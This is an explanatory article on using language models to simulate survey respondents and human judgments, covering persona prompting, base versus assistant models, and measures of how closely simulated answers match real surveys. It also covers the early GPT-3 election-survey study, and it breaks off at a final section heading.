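# Simulating human preferences and judgments with language models

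## How a language model answers as a person

Simulating human preferences with a language model means having the model answer where a researcher or a company would otherwise ask a person. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next in a document, one small piece at a time. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues had an early model, GPT-3, answer an American election survey many times, each time as a different voter described to it. This method, now known as silicon sampling, spread quickly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) counted 75 papers posted to one preprint server since January 2023 that used simulated people in place of survey respondents or experimental subjects. Other researchers use models to label text, compare the outputs of AI systems, or play the customer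 in a test conversation.

### Predicting text that many people wrote

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as finding the likely next tokens, assuming the text comes from the same source as the public text of the internet.

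A language model learns about people from its training text, because what follows in a document depends on who is writing it. A letter to a newspaper that opens with a complaint about property taxes will probably continue differently from one that opens with praise for the new bike lanes, and a model can predict both well only if it uses cues about the writer.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A third of the authors believed a set of statements A, a third believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. The articles it generated contradicted one another, as the originals did, but each matched one of the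 three types of author, in nearly the original proportions (31, 33 and 36 percent). Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for A articles, it produced A statements 89 percent of the time.

Real text is much messier, and real models infer the speaker less cleanly. In an example from Andreas, a GPT-3 model continued a sentence about never having eaten grilled cheese before a mother's death with the detail that she always made it. Later models make fewer such mistakes. Even in real models, a description of a speaker at the top of a text shifts the probabilities of everything below it.

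Training text also stops at some date, called the training cutoff. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Playing a well-informed person, it names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. Similarly, a simulated voter's answers won't reflect a scandal that broke last week unless the researcher describes it in the prompt.

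### One question, from persona to answer

Suppose a polling firm wants to know what Americans think of congestion charges. It writes a persona, meaning a description of the person whom the model is to answer as, and puts the question and its options underneath. The whole prompt might look like this:

> You are a 58-year-old woman. You live in a small town in Ohio, work as a nurse, are married and have two children. You usually vote Republican. Answer as this person would.
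>
> Should large cities charge drivers a fee to enter the center at rush hour?
>
> A. Yes  B. No  C. Not sure
>
> Answer:

The model now assigns probabilities to the next token. Say it gives 0.27 to "A", 0.61 to "B" and 0.08 to "C", and spreads the remaining 0.04 over other tokens, such as an "I" that would begin a full sentence. (These numbers are invented.)

The firm can read the probabilities directly. It drops the stray 0.04, rescales the rest to add up to one, and gets 28 percent yes, 64 percent no and 8 percent not sure. Or it can let the model produce a single reply, usually "B" and sometimes "A", and record it as it would a person's answer. To build a silicon sample, the firm repeats this for, say, a thousand personas that together match the makeup of the population, then averages the probabilities or counts the replies.

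The two readings agree on average only if the program draws replies in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how it draws them. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token. If all thousand personas had the nurse's probabilities, averaging those probabilities would give 64 percent no, while counting replies at temperature zero would give 100 percent no.

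The persona fits many possible women, and the model has not settled on one of them, so the 64 percent is not a measure of the nurse's own doubt. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object, but it has not chosen one. If a player regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The nurse's opinion on congestion charges is likewise undetermined until the program draws a token.

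In practice researchers use more than these two readings, and the choice can affect how well the simulated answers match real ones. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten models to four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Some methods read the probabilities of the first token. Others forced the model to return one valid option, had it write freely and then sorted the text into an option, or had it write out a probability for every option. Switching from first-token probabilities to a forced choice raised the score for matching individual voters by 0.15 on an American election survey and by 0.24 on a German one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of American attitude questions it made no clear difference. Part of the gain came from small models, which often began their answers with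 something other than an option. Having the model reason in writing before it answered did not consistently improve the results.

Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters, changes that should not alter anyone's opinion. In the largest models, agreement across these variants was 0.74 for forced choice and 0.27 for first-token probabilities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A good part of what looks like opinion in first-token probabilities therefore comes from the layout of the question.

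### What the researcher supplies about the person

The nurse's persona contains only demographic traits, which are the most common kind of conditioning. Conditioning means giving the model information that shifts its probabilities. Traits are easy to get because every survey records them. Lam and colleagues wrote personas for 2,012 people in Singapore from 14 variables, including age, religion, household language and parents' education. But a model cannot use traits to tell apart two people who share them. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić gives an example from a national survey of what Americans eat. Women of the same age band, weight band and ethnicity, none of them on a special diet, take in very different amounts of energy, and a model that receives only this profile cannot tell them apart.

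A second kind of information is the person's earlier answers. The prompt template in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Effective and Efficient LLM Social Survey Simulation* (2026) places these between the persona and the new question, starting with the old question most similar to the new one. It instructs the model to treat the earlier answers only as evidence of behavior. An earlier answer from the nurse on fuel taxes would help the model more than the number of children she has.

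The third kind is an interview. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They put the transcripts, averaging about 6,500 words, into the prompt. The latest revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, compares all three kinds on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Given only demographic traits, the model picked a person's actual answer 60.4 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 percent, so the traits added almost no information about individuals. The model scored 69.3 percent with earlier survey answers, 69.4 percent with interviews, and 72.8 percent with both. The researchers removed the target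 questions and closely related ones from the inputs so that the model could not simply copy the answers.

All of these methods are forms of prompting, which adds information to the text the model reads without changing the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The researcher uses a set of human answers, each paired with the question and a description of the person who gave it, and adjusts the parameters until the model assigns higher probability to those answers. Gligorić describes the usual arrangement, in which one wave of a survey supplies the training examples and the model then answers for new participants in the next wave.

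Park and colleagues measured both prompting and fine-tuning on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model reached 69.0 percent when prompted with interviews and survey answers, and 75.2 percent with the same inputs after fine-tuning on other participants' answers. Fine-tuning with demographic traits alone yielded only 62.2 percent, so training did not make up for the lack of detail about each person. Fine-tuning also needed human answers to the questions under study, which a firm with a new question does not have.

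### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. For example, a base model given the first half of a forum quarrel will continue the quarrel. Developers then adjust the model, in a stage called post-training or assistant training, so that one character, the Assistant who replies to a user, gives helpful and accurate answers and avoids harmful ones.

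Part of that second stage usually relies on human comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one, which gives a pairwise preference label. No company can pay people to judge every reply a model produces during training, so developers use these labels to train a reward model. The reward model takes a request and a reply and returns a number, which should be higher for the reply that raters would prefer. The developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. A reward model is already a narrow simulation of human preference, since it predicts what a pool of raters would choose, usually without a persona.

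Assistant training makes a model easier to instruct, but it may also make it worse at simulating a group of people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their assistant-trained versions on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. For emulation, the model answered as one interviewee after another, and the researchers added up the replies. For estimation, the model directly stated what share of a group would choose each option. The base models came closer to the human results in every emulation comparison, while the assistant-trained models usually did better at estimation. The assistant-trained models' interview replies were also 8 to 14 times more alike than the base models', even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety.

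The base models led, but on one of the two distance measures they beat a guess of equal shares for every option in only 11 of 21 comparisons. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated behavior, supports the general pattern. In its tests, base models were more accurate on questions that divide people, while assistant-trained models were more accurate where most people agree.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant-trained model asked to answer as a Republican nurse, for example, answers as an Assistant playing that nurse, and that every persona passes through this single character. They also acknowledge a simpler possible cause, which is that post-training may just make output less varied, whatever the persona. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. They also could not check whether the pattern holds in the strongest current models, because developers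 do not release the base versions.

### Four jobs

The same machinery can take over quite different work.

| Job | What the model receives | What it returns | Whom it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A persona and a survey question | An answer | A member of a survey sample |
| Experimental participant | A persona and the material for one condition | A reaction to compare across conditions | A recruited subject |
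| Rater | A text, or two outputs side by side | A label, a score or a preference | A paid annotator |
| User of an AI system | A persona, a goal and the conversation so far | The next message | A test user or customer |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) merges the first two, putting surveys, interviews and experiments under a single "subject" role. The difference matters for judging the results, because researchers use surveys to measure the level of an opinion and experiments to measure how much something changes it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) took a study in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them after seeing a credibility label from an AI system. They wrote one prompt for each human rating, containing the persona,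 the headline and any label. A model whose ratings were all one point too high would be inaccurate as a survey respondent but could still reproduce the effect of the label.

A model acting as a rater judges the item it is shown, often without being told who the rater is. When the item is a pair of AI outputs, the model produces the same kind of preference labels that developers otherwise buy from people. A model simulating a user has the most open-ended of the four tasks. Each message it writes depends on the assistant's last reply, so an odd message early on can lead to a conversation that no real user would have had.

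*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals to replace people with language models, thirteen of them papers and three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited the prospect of more diverse data, and six cited sparing participants harm, for instance in research on what to say to someone who is suicidal or in provoking AI systems into harmful output.

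Simulating survey respondents saves money. Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 but gives no source. Lam and colleagues paid about one cent per simulated respondent when they sent the questionnaire in pieces, and half a cent when they sent it all at once, which took three seconds. The simulated respondents gave the same answer as their human counterparts on only about 40 percent of the items, so the price per usable answer is harder to state.

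Access to people who are hard to survey is the more doubtful reason for using simulation. Hoq and Weninger say simulation could let researchers study groups such as hard-to-reach populations, rare subgroups and even people of past eras. Agnew and colleagues object that models at the time most readily reproduced the opinions of liberal, highly educated people with high incomes, and did worse for older, religious or widowed people. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but this is difficult to check for groups that surveys rarely reach, because researchers have few human answers to compare with the simulated ones.

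## Measuring how close simulated answers are to human ones

Researchers compare simulated answers with human ones in several ways, and a simulation that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Hu, Baumann and colleagues built SimBench partly because earlier studies used different tasks and measures, so nobody could compare their results. The overall split of answers to a single question is the easiest thing to match, and it is much harder to produce a set of simulated people who resemble real people across a whole questionnaire.

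### One question at a time

Suppose the polling firm's simulated sample splits 28 percent yes, 64 percent no and 8 percent not sure on congestion charges, and a real survey then finds 35, 50 and 15 percent. (These numbers are invented as well.) The errors are 7, 14 and 7 percentage points. The total variation distance combines them into one number, half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

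> TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of real people who choose option k, and qₖ is the share of simulated respondents who do. In the example, TV = ½ (0.07 + 0.14 + 0.07) = 0.14, so 14 percent of the simulated respondents would have to switch answers for the two distributions to match. Two surveys of real people would also have a TV above zero, because with 1,000 respondents, chance alone can move a share near 50 percent by three points.

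Total variation ignores the order of the options. If 20 percent of a sample moves from "very happy" to "quite happy", the distance is 0.2, the same as if they had moved to "not at all happy". For ordered answers, *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses the earth mover's distance, which also counts how far the answers move. On a four-point happiness scale, it gives 0.07 for the smaller shift and 0.2 for the larger one.

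A good overall percentage may hide subgroup errors that cancel out. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), written for the survey company Verasight, reports that the company's first simulated samples came within four points of the human result on frequently asked political questions, but that the errors within subgroups were larger.

On rating scales, researchers also compare the spread of the answers. One measure is the variance ratio, the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human ones. If half of a group rates its trust in the police at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, the mean is 5 and the variance is 9. If half of the simulated answers are 4 and half are 6, the mean is the same but the variance is 1, so the ratio is one ninth. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers vary less than the human ones, which is called flattening.

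A wider spread in simulated answers does not always make them closer to human ones. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) used four language models to simulate respondents to a 2024 European Union survey on attitudes toward AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individuals' answers, but other models sometimes matched the spread of human answers better. In some cases, answers with a wider spread had the wrong average or matched individuals poorly.

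D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional statistical models on the survey's own answers. These models predicted individuals' answers best, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers. Good predictions normally vary less than the answers they predict. If half the people with the same profile answer 2 and half answer 8, predicting 5 for all of them gives the smallest squared error.

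### Matching individual people

Individual accuracy is the share of answers on which a simulated respondent agrees with the real person it stands for. Suppose 60 percent of a group says yes to a question, and nothing in the personas helps predict who they are. A simulation that answers yes for everyone is right 60 percent of the time, while one that reproduces the 60/40 split at random is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, even though it gets the distribution right. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the most accurate one may therefore choose the one whose answers vary least.

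Raw accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *SocioBench* (2025), a benchmark with more than 480,000 respondent records from over 30 countries, models matched individuals' answers 30 to 40 percent of the time. That would be worse than random guessing on yes/no questions but might be decent on questions with ten options. *SocioBench* lists its sole reliance on individual accuracy as a limitation.

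When a survey company asks people the same questions two weeks later, some of their answers change. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by retest consistency, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a model is 68 percent accurate and people repeat 80 percent of their answers, the model's normalized score is 85 percent. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interview-based simulations of Park and colleagues also reached 85 percent on this measure in their 2024 version.

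A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. In the invented example, always guessing the most common answer might be right 60 percent of the time, which already gives a normalized score of 0.75. The score can also exceed 1. Someone who says yes on 90 percent of occasions repeats her own answer only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes for her is right 90 percent of the time.

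### Differences between groups and links between questions

Many surveys are meant to show how groups differ, which can't be seen from the overall split of answers. Da Silva and colleagues construct three hypothetical simulations whose pooled answers match a survey exactly. In the first, every group has the same distribution of answers. In the second, the groups differ too much. In the third, they differ by the right amount, but the differences are between the wrong groups. Average accuracy per group is nearly the same for all three.

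Da Silva and colleagues therefore add a structure score. They measure the distance between every pair of groups, once in the survey and once in the simulation, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means both lists rank the pairs in the same order, from closest to farthest apart. They tested eight models on questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. Seven were current models, mostly small open ones, and one was older. Some had extra cultural training. Across 164 combinations of model variant, question and method of getting an answer, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure score was about 0.06. Sampling noise in the human groups also lowers the structure score, so even a perfect simulation would not reach 1, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a median this close to zero.

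D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found more encouraging results in their European data. For general attitudes toward AI, several models kept much of the real ordering of age and education groups, even where the level of the answers was off. The models did much worse on attitudes toward specific uses of AI at work. The right order may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether older people are more skeptical, but it would not help one who has to fill in missing answers.

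A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer to each question but fail to reproduce how one person's answers are related. Suppose 50 of 100 people answer yes to two questions and the other 50 answer no to both. A simulation has 25 people in each of the four combinations: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Each question gets 50 percent yes, as it does among the real people. But the correlation between the answers is 1 among the real people and 0 among the simulated ones, and half of the simulated people hold a pair of opinions that none of the real people hold.

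Language models tend to make the opposite mistake, portraying people as more ideologically consistent than they are. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' answers correlated with one another much more strongly than people's did, and a single dimension explained more of their variation.

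Choi and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which simulation method performs best. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. Each person's discernment score is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. In one simulation, the model rated all the claims in a single prompt that included five real respondents as examples, and in another it rated one claim at a time without examples.

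The version with examples came closer to the real distribution of discernment scores, with an earth mover's distance of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the version without examples. It did worse at reproducing how discernment correlates with traits such as age and open-mindedness, scoring 0.51 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also did worse at ranking individuals, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.31. These results come from one survey, and the examples came from one pilot sample of 74 people, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

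### Whole respondents

A simulation can match the correlation between answers to every pair of questions and still contain people whose full set of answers resembles no real person's. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures this using a distance between people, defined as their average difference over the questions both answered. For a question with unordered options, the difference is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For a scale, it is the gap between the answers divided by the scale's length.

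For each real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance that 95 percent of people fall within, and divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. The result is the respondent coverage gap:

> RCG = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H)

H stands for the human respondents and G for the generated ones. A value of 1 means the generated respondents are as close to real people as another sample of real people would be. Higher values mean that some real people have no close match among the generated respondents.

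The formula makes sense only for long questionnaires. In the example with two questions, every real person has an exact match among the simulated ones, and the problem is the 50 extra simulated people with mixed opinions. With 100 questions, there are far too many combinations of answers for random draws to produce the realistic ones. Kumagae and Kaneko also compute the ratio in reverse, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, to detect simulated people who don't resemble any real one.

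One study used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, which had 2,594 respondents, and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies, which had 5,453. It formed groups of at least 100 people who shared up to eight traits, and had six language models generate 100 simulated respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

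For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko also generated respondents without a language model, using independent sampling and a Gaussian copula. Independent sampling draws each answer separately from the group's real distribution for that question, so it loses all links between questions. A Gaussian copula preserves the links between pairs of questions by drawing one normally distributed number per question, with the numbers correlated as the human answers are. It then converts each number into an answer so that the share choosing each option matches the human data.

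| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | After calibration | Election study | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
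| Independent sampling | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Another human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |

All six models did worse than independent sampling, which ignores how opinions go together. But the comparison favored the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same people, while the language models received no human answers. When they fitted the baselines to 100 other people from each group, the copula's gap on the World Values Survey rose from 1.047 to 1.088, still well below the best language model's 1.186. (These figures cover only the larger groups.) On the election study, Llama-3.3-70B then matched independent sampling. The baselines still needed 100 real answers to every question, so they are useful for comparison, but a firm with an untested questionnaire could not use them in place of a language model.

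Calibration shows how much of the gap comes from errors on single questions. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to each question until the share of people giving each answer matched the human data. This removed roughly 30 to 50 percent of the excess over 1. Every model then did better than independent sampling, but none did as well as the copula. The rest of the excess must come largely from how answers combine within a person.

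Larger models came closer to human answers on the election study, but not consistently on the World Values Survey. On a smaller selection of groups, replacing gpt-5.4-nano with gpt-5.4 lowered the gap from 1.270 to 1.199 on the World Values Survey and from 1.390 to 1.262 on the election study. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the small Gemini model on the World Values Survey (1.238 against 1.218) but better on the election study (1.250 against 1.356). The larger models' simulated respondents were also more alike. On the World Values Survey, the reverse ratio fell to 0.69 for both models, which means the simulated people resembled typical real people but did not match the unusual ones.

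Putting all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt lowered the gap for every model. gemma-4-12B then had a smaller gap than independent sampling on the World Values Survey (1.113 versus 1.161), but the copula still did better in every test. Generating more simulated respondents also lowered the gap, but slowly. Three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.17 with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones.

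Older measures can miss this failure. One published score uses the average answers of demographic groups to compute correlations between questions. On the World Values Survey, independent sampling scores 0.994, while two random halves of the human data score 0.995. The scores are so close because shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a group changes which answers each person gave together but leaves the group's averages the same. Kumagae and Kaneko tested only American surveys and ordinary prompting, so fine-tuned models or personas built from long interviews might do better.

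### Five patterns in seven surveys

Much social research is about incomes, marriages and careers, which a test of opinions does not cover. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSDataBench, a benchmark that compares the output of 15 models with data from seven surveys. Four follow the same people over time, including the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and Britain's Understanding Society. The other three, including the US Census and the General Social Survey, record people at a single point in time.

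The benchmark covers five kinds of statistical pattern: the distribution of one variable, such as income; the association between two variables, such as education and income; how well several traits together predict an outcome; the order in which life events such as marriage happen; and how that order varies with a person's characteristics. A simulation could have the right number of married people but be wrong about when they married, for example by having everyone marry at the same stage of life.

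Xie and colleagues found that the models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types. They gave the models little information about each person, so the models might do better with richer descriptions. In preliminary tests, training a model on data from the domain made the patterns more realistic.

Realistic patterns in simulated answers do not guarantee that a simulation will react to a change as people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, scored the same simulated answers on how realistic they were and how accurately they estimated treatment effects, using three models and an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The two scores were weakly correlated, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. Hullman, Broska and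 colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that adjusting prompts or models until simulated and human answers look interchangeable gives no formal guarantee about the next study.

### Prediction or recall

All of these measures are less informative when the human answers are already public, because those answers may be in the model's training text. Survey organizations publish tables of results, newspapers report them, and researchers post entire data files. Suppose a model estimates that 41 percent of Republican women support some policy, and a published survey found 42. The model may have inferred its figure from what such women write, or it may have drawn on the survey result in its training text. The score is the same either way, but only the ability to infer answers helps a firm with a new question.

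Researchers usually cannot check what a commercial model was trained on, and public benchmarks may already be in the training data, so *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends private test data. The same problem affects well-known experiments, as *Simulating Public Opinion* mentions when discussing attempts to replicate them with models. Memorization should normally raise a score, so it is more of a concern for good results than for bad ones. When models fail on an old public survey, as they did with the World Values Survey, memorization is unlikely to explain the failure.

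The cleanest way to keep people's answers out of the model's training data is to ask the questions after its training cutoff and give the model no web access. Elections work especially well because the result does not exist until people have voted. *Beyond words* (Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an established psychological scale with a newly developed one that could not have been in the model's training data.

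Verasight collected new questions from pollsters and market researchers in December 2025, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had a model answer for the same people based on their demographic traits. The simulated answers failed to reproduce the human patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Its earlier test on familiar political questions found a four-point error. Recall may have helped on those questions, but the new ones may also have been harder.

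A test can be unfair even if it uses surveys conducted after the model's training cutoff. Opinion on many standing questions barely changes from year to year, so a model can appear to predict this year's figure by repeating last year's from its training data. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with a forecast that just repeats the last published result. Conversely, a model may miss a shift in opinion only because the event that caused it happened after the cutoff. Adding news of the event to the prompt shows whether the model can predict people's reactions.

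## GPT-3 and the American National Election Studies

Silicon sampling began with *Out of One, Many*, which first appeared as a preprint in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, a team of three political scientists and three computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used GPT-3, a model that could only continue text. They wrote its personas from the records of thousands of real survey respondents, then compared the model's answers with the respondents'. Most of the respondents came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters.

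### Many biases in one model

Researchers already knew that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. Most treated this bias as a single property of a model and tried to reduce it. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, because many different groups wrote the text, and that a description of the speaker determines which ones appear. If a model is hostile toward Republicans when it answers as a Democrat, and toward Democrats when it answers as a Republican, researchers can use its answers to study how partisans see each other.

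They called the property they were looking for algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model match those within real groups of people. They proposed four criteria for it:

- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** people who read an answer can infer key facts about the persona behind it.
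- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** answers, traits and behavior relate to one another as they do in human data.

Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for fidelity, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. Two readers can therefore disagree about whether the same results show that a model has enough fidelity.

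The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. Silicon sampling corrects for this by taking the mix of personas from a survey:

> P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) P(B)

The model supplies P(V | B), the chance that a person with persona B casts vote V, and the survey supplies P(B), the share of such people in the population. Suppose 5 percent of Democrats and 95 percent of Republicans vote for the Republican candidate, and a model has learned both figures from text, two thirds of which was written by Democrats. Without a persona, the model would put the Republican vote at 35 percent. With personas divided equally between the parties, the estimate rises to 50 percent. The correction works only if the model predicts each group's votes accurately.

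To test the first two criteria, Argyle and colleagues used a survey that had asked people for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. GPT-3 wrote lists while simulating the same respondents, and 2,873 hired readers judged lists from both sources. The readers took GPT-3's lists to be human about as often as the human-written lists (61.2 versus 61.7 percent). They guessed the respondent's party correctly less often from GPT-3's lists (52.2 versus 59.5 percent), but still more often than the 33 percent expected by chance.

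### Predicting the vote

For the vote, the researchers turned each respondent's survey answers into a backstory, a persona written in the first person. It covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state. The nurse from Ohio might have received something like this:

> I am from Ohio. Racially, I am white. I am a woman. I am 58 years old. Politically, I am a strong Republican. I attend church. In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for

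The researchers added up GPT-3's probabilities for next tokens that indicated each candidate, such as "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican" for Trump, and ignored the rest. For one 29-year-old from Louisiana, a churchgoing strong Republican, this gave Trump 96 percent and Clinton 4 percent. To compare the results with individual votes, they counted a probability above 50 percent for Trump as a Republican vote.

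| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share according to GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on individual votes, whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean toward a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |
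| White respondents | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| Black respondents | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Hispanic respondents | 86% | 90% | 83% |

Argyle and colleagues took the 2020 results as a sign that the method could work beyond the training data, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Agreement on individual votes was indeed slightly higher than before. But the Republican share among the human respondents fell by 6.5 points between 2016 and 2020, while GPT-3's estimate rose by 4. A pollster who relied on the silicon samples would have seen a swing toward Trump when the survey showed one away from him. (The 2020 backstories also lacked the respondent's state and feelings about the flag.)

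Vote choice is easy to predict for a model that knows a person's party and ideology. Simply predicting that all partisans vote for their own party's candidate would be right for most voters. This doesn't work for pure independents, and for them GPT-3 did little better than a coin toss, especially in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict, because its members know and care less about politics and are more torn between the candidates.

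When the researchers removed parts of the backstory, party was the most useful single item. It did not account for all of the accuracy, though, and a backstory without party or ideology did better than any one of its remaining parts alone. Some items, such as state and interest in politics, slightly lowered accuracy. A 2026 study of vote choice in 2024 by Sen and colleagues also found that adding attitudes such as party and ideology to the persona improved results more than anything else, but there is no comparable label for a question about congestion charges.

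The last study in *Out of One, Many* tested GPT-3 on questions beyond voting. The researchers gave it a mock interview containing a person's real answers to 11 questions from the 2016 survey and had it answer a twelfth. They repeated this with each question in turn, and used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related. On average, the values for GPT-3's answers differed from the human values by 0.026. The difference was larger for some pairs, such as churchgoing and discussing politics, which had a value of 0.01 among real respondents but 0.14 when GPT-3 supplied the second answer. Every pair contained one real answer, so this task was easier than inventing all of a respondent's answers.

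Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to try out question wordings and find hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They noted that the word-list study had cost $29 on GPT-3. They also wrote that such models could be useful without human data, once researchers had established the models' fidelity for the topic. Ethan Busby, a co-author, said that artificial personas should not replace surveys of real people.

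### Feelings toward social groups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, studied feelings toward groups instead of votes. ANES respondents rate groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 surveys and had it answer 30 times for each. They then compared its ratings of 11 groups, including the two parties, liberals, Muslims and Christians, with the human ratings. OpenAI had trained this model as an assistant, which tends to make answers less varied.

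All 11 overall averages were within one human standard deviation of the real average, though that is a lenient standard because people's ratings vary so much. The order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also mostly right. The errors were larger within parties. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors were often 10 or 20 points.

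The simulated answers also varied too little, which would mislead a researcher planning a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a study of whether the gap between partisans' feelings toward their own party and the other one had grown since 2012. The change was 7.8 points in the human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and 12.5 points in ChatGPT's answers, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The required sample grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need 129 respondents based on the human data but would plan for only 16 based on ChatGPT's answers. A study that small would probably miss the change.

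### Correct averages, wrong relationships

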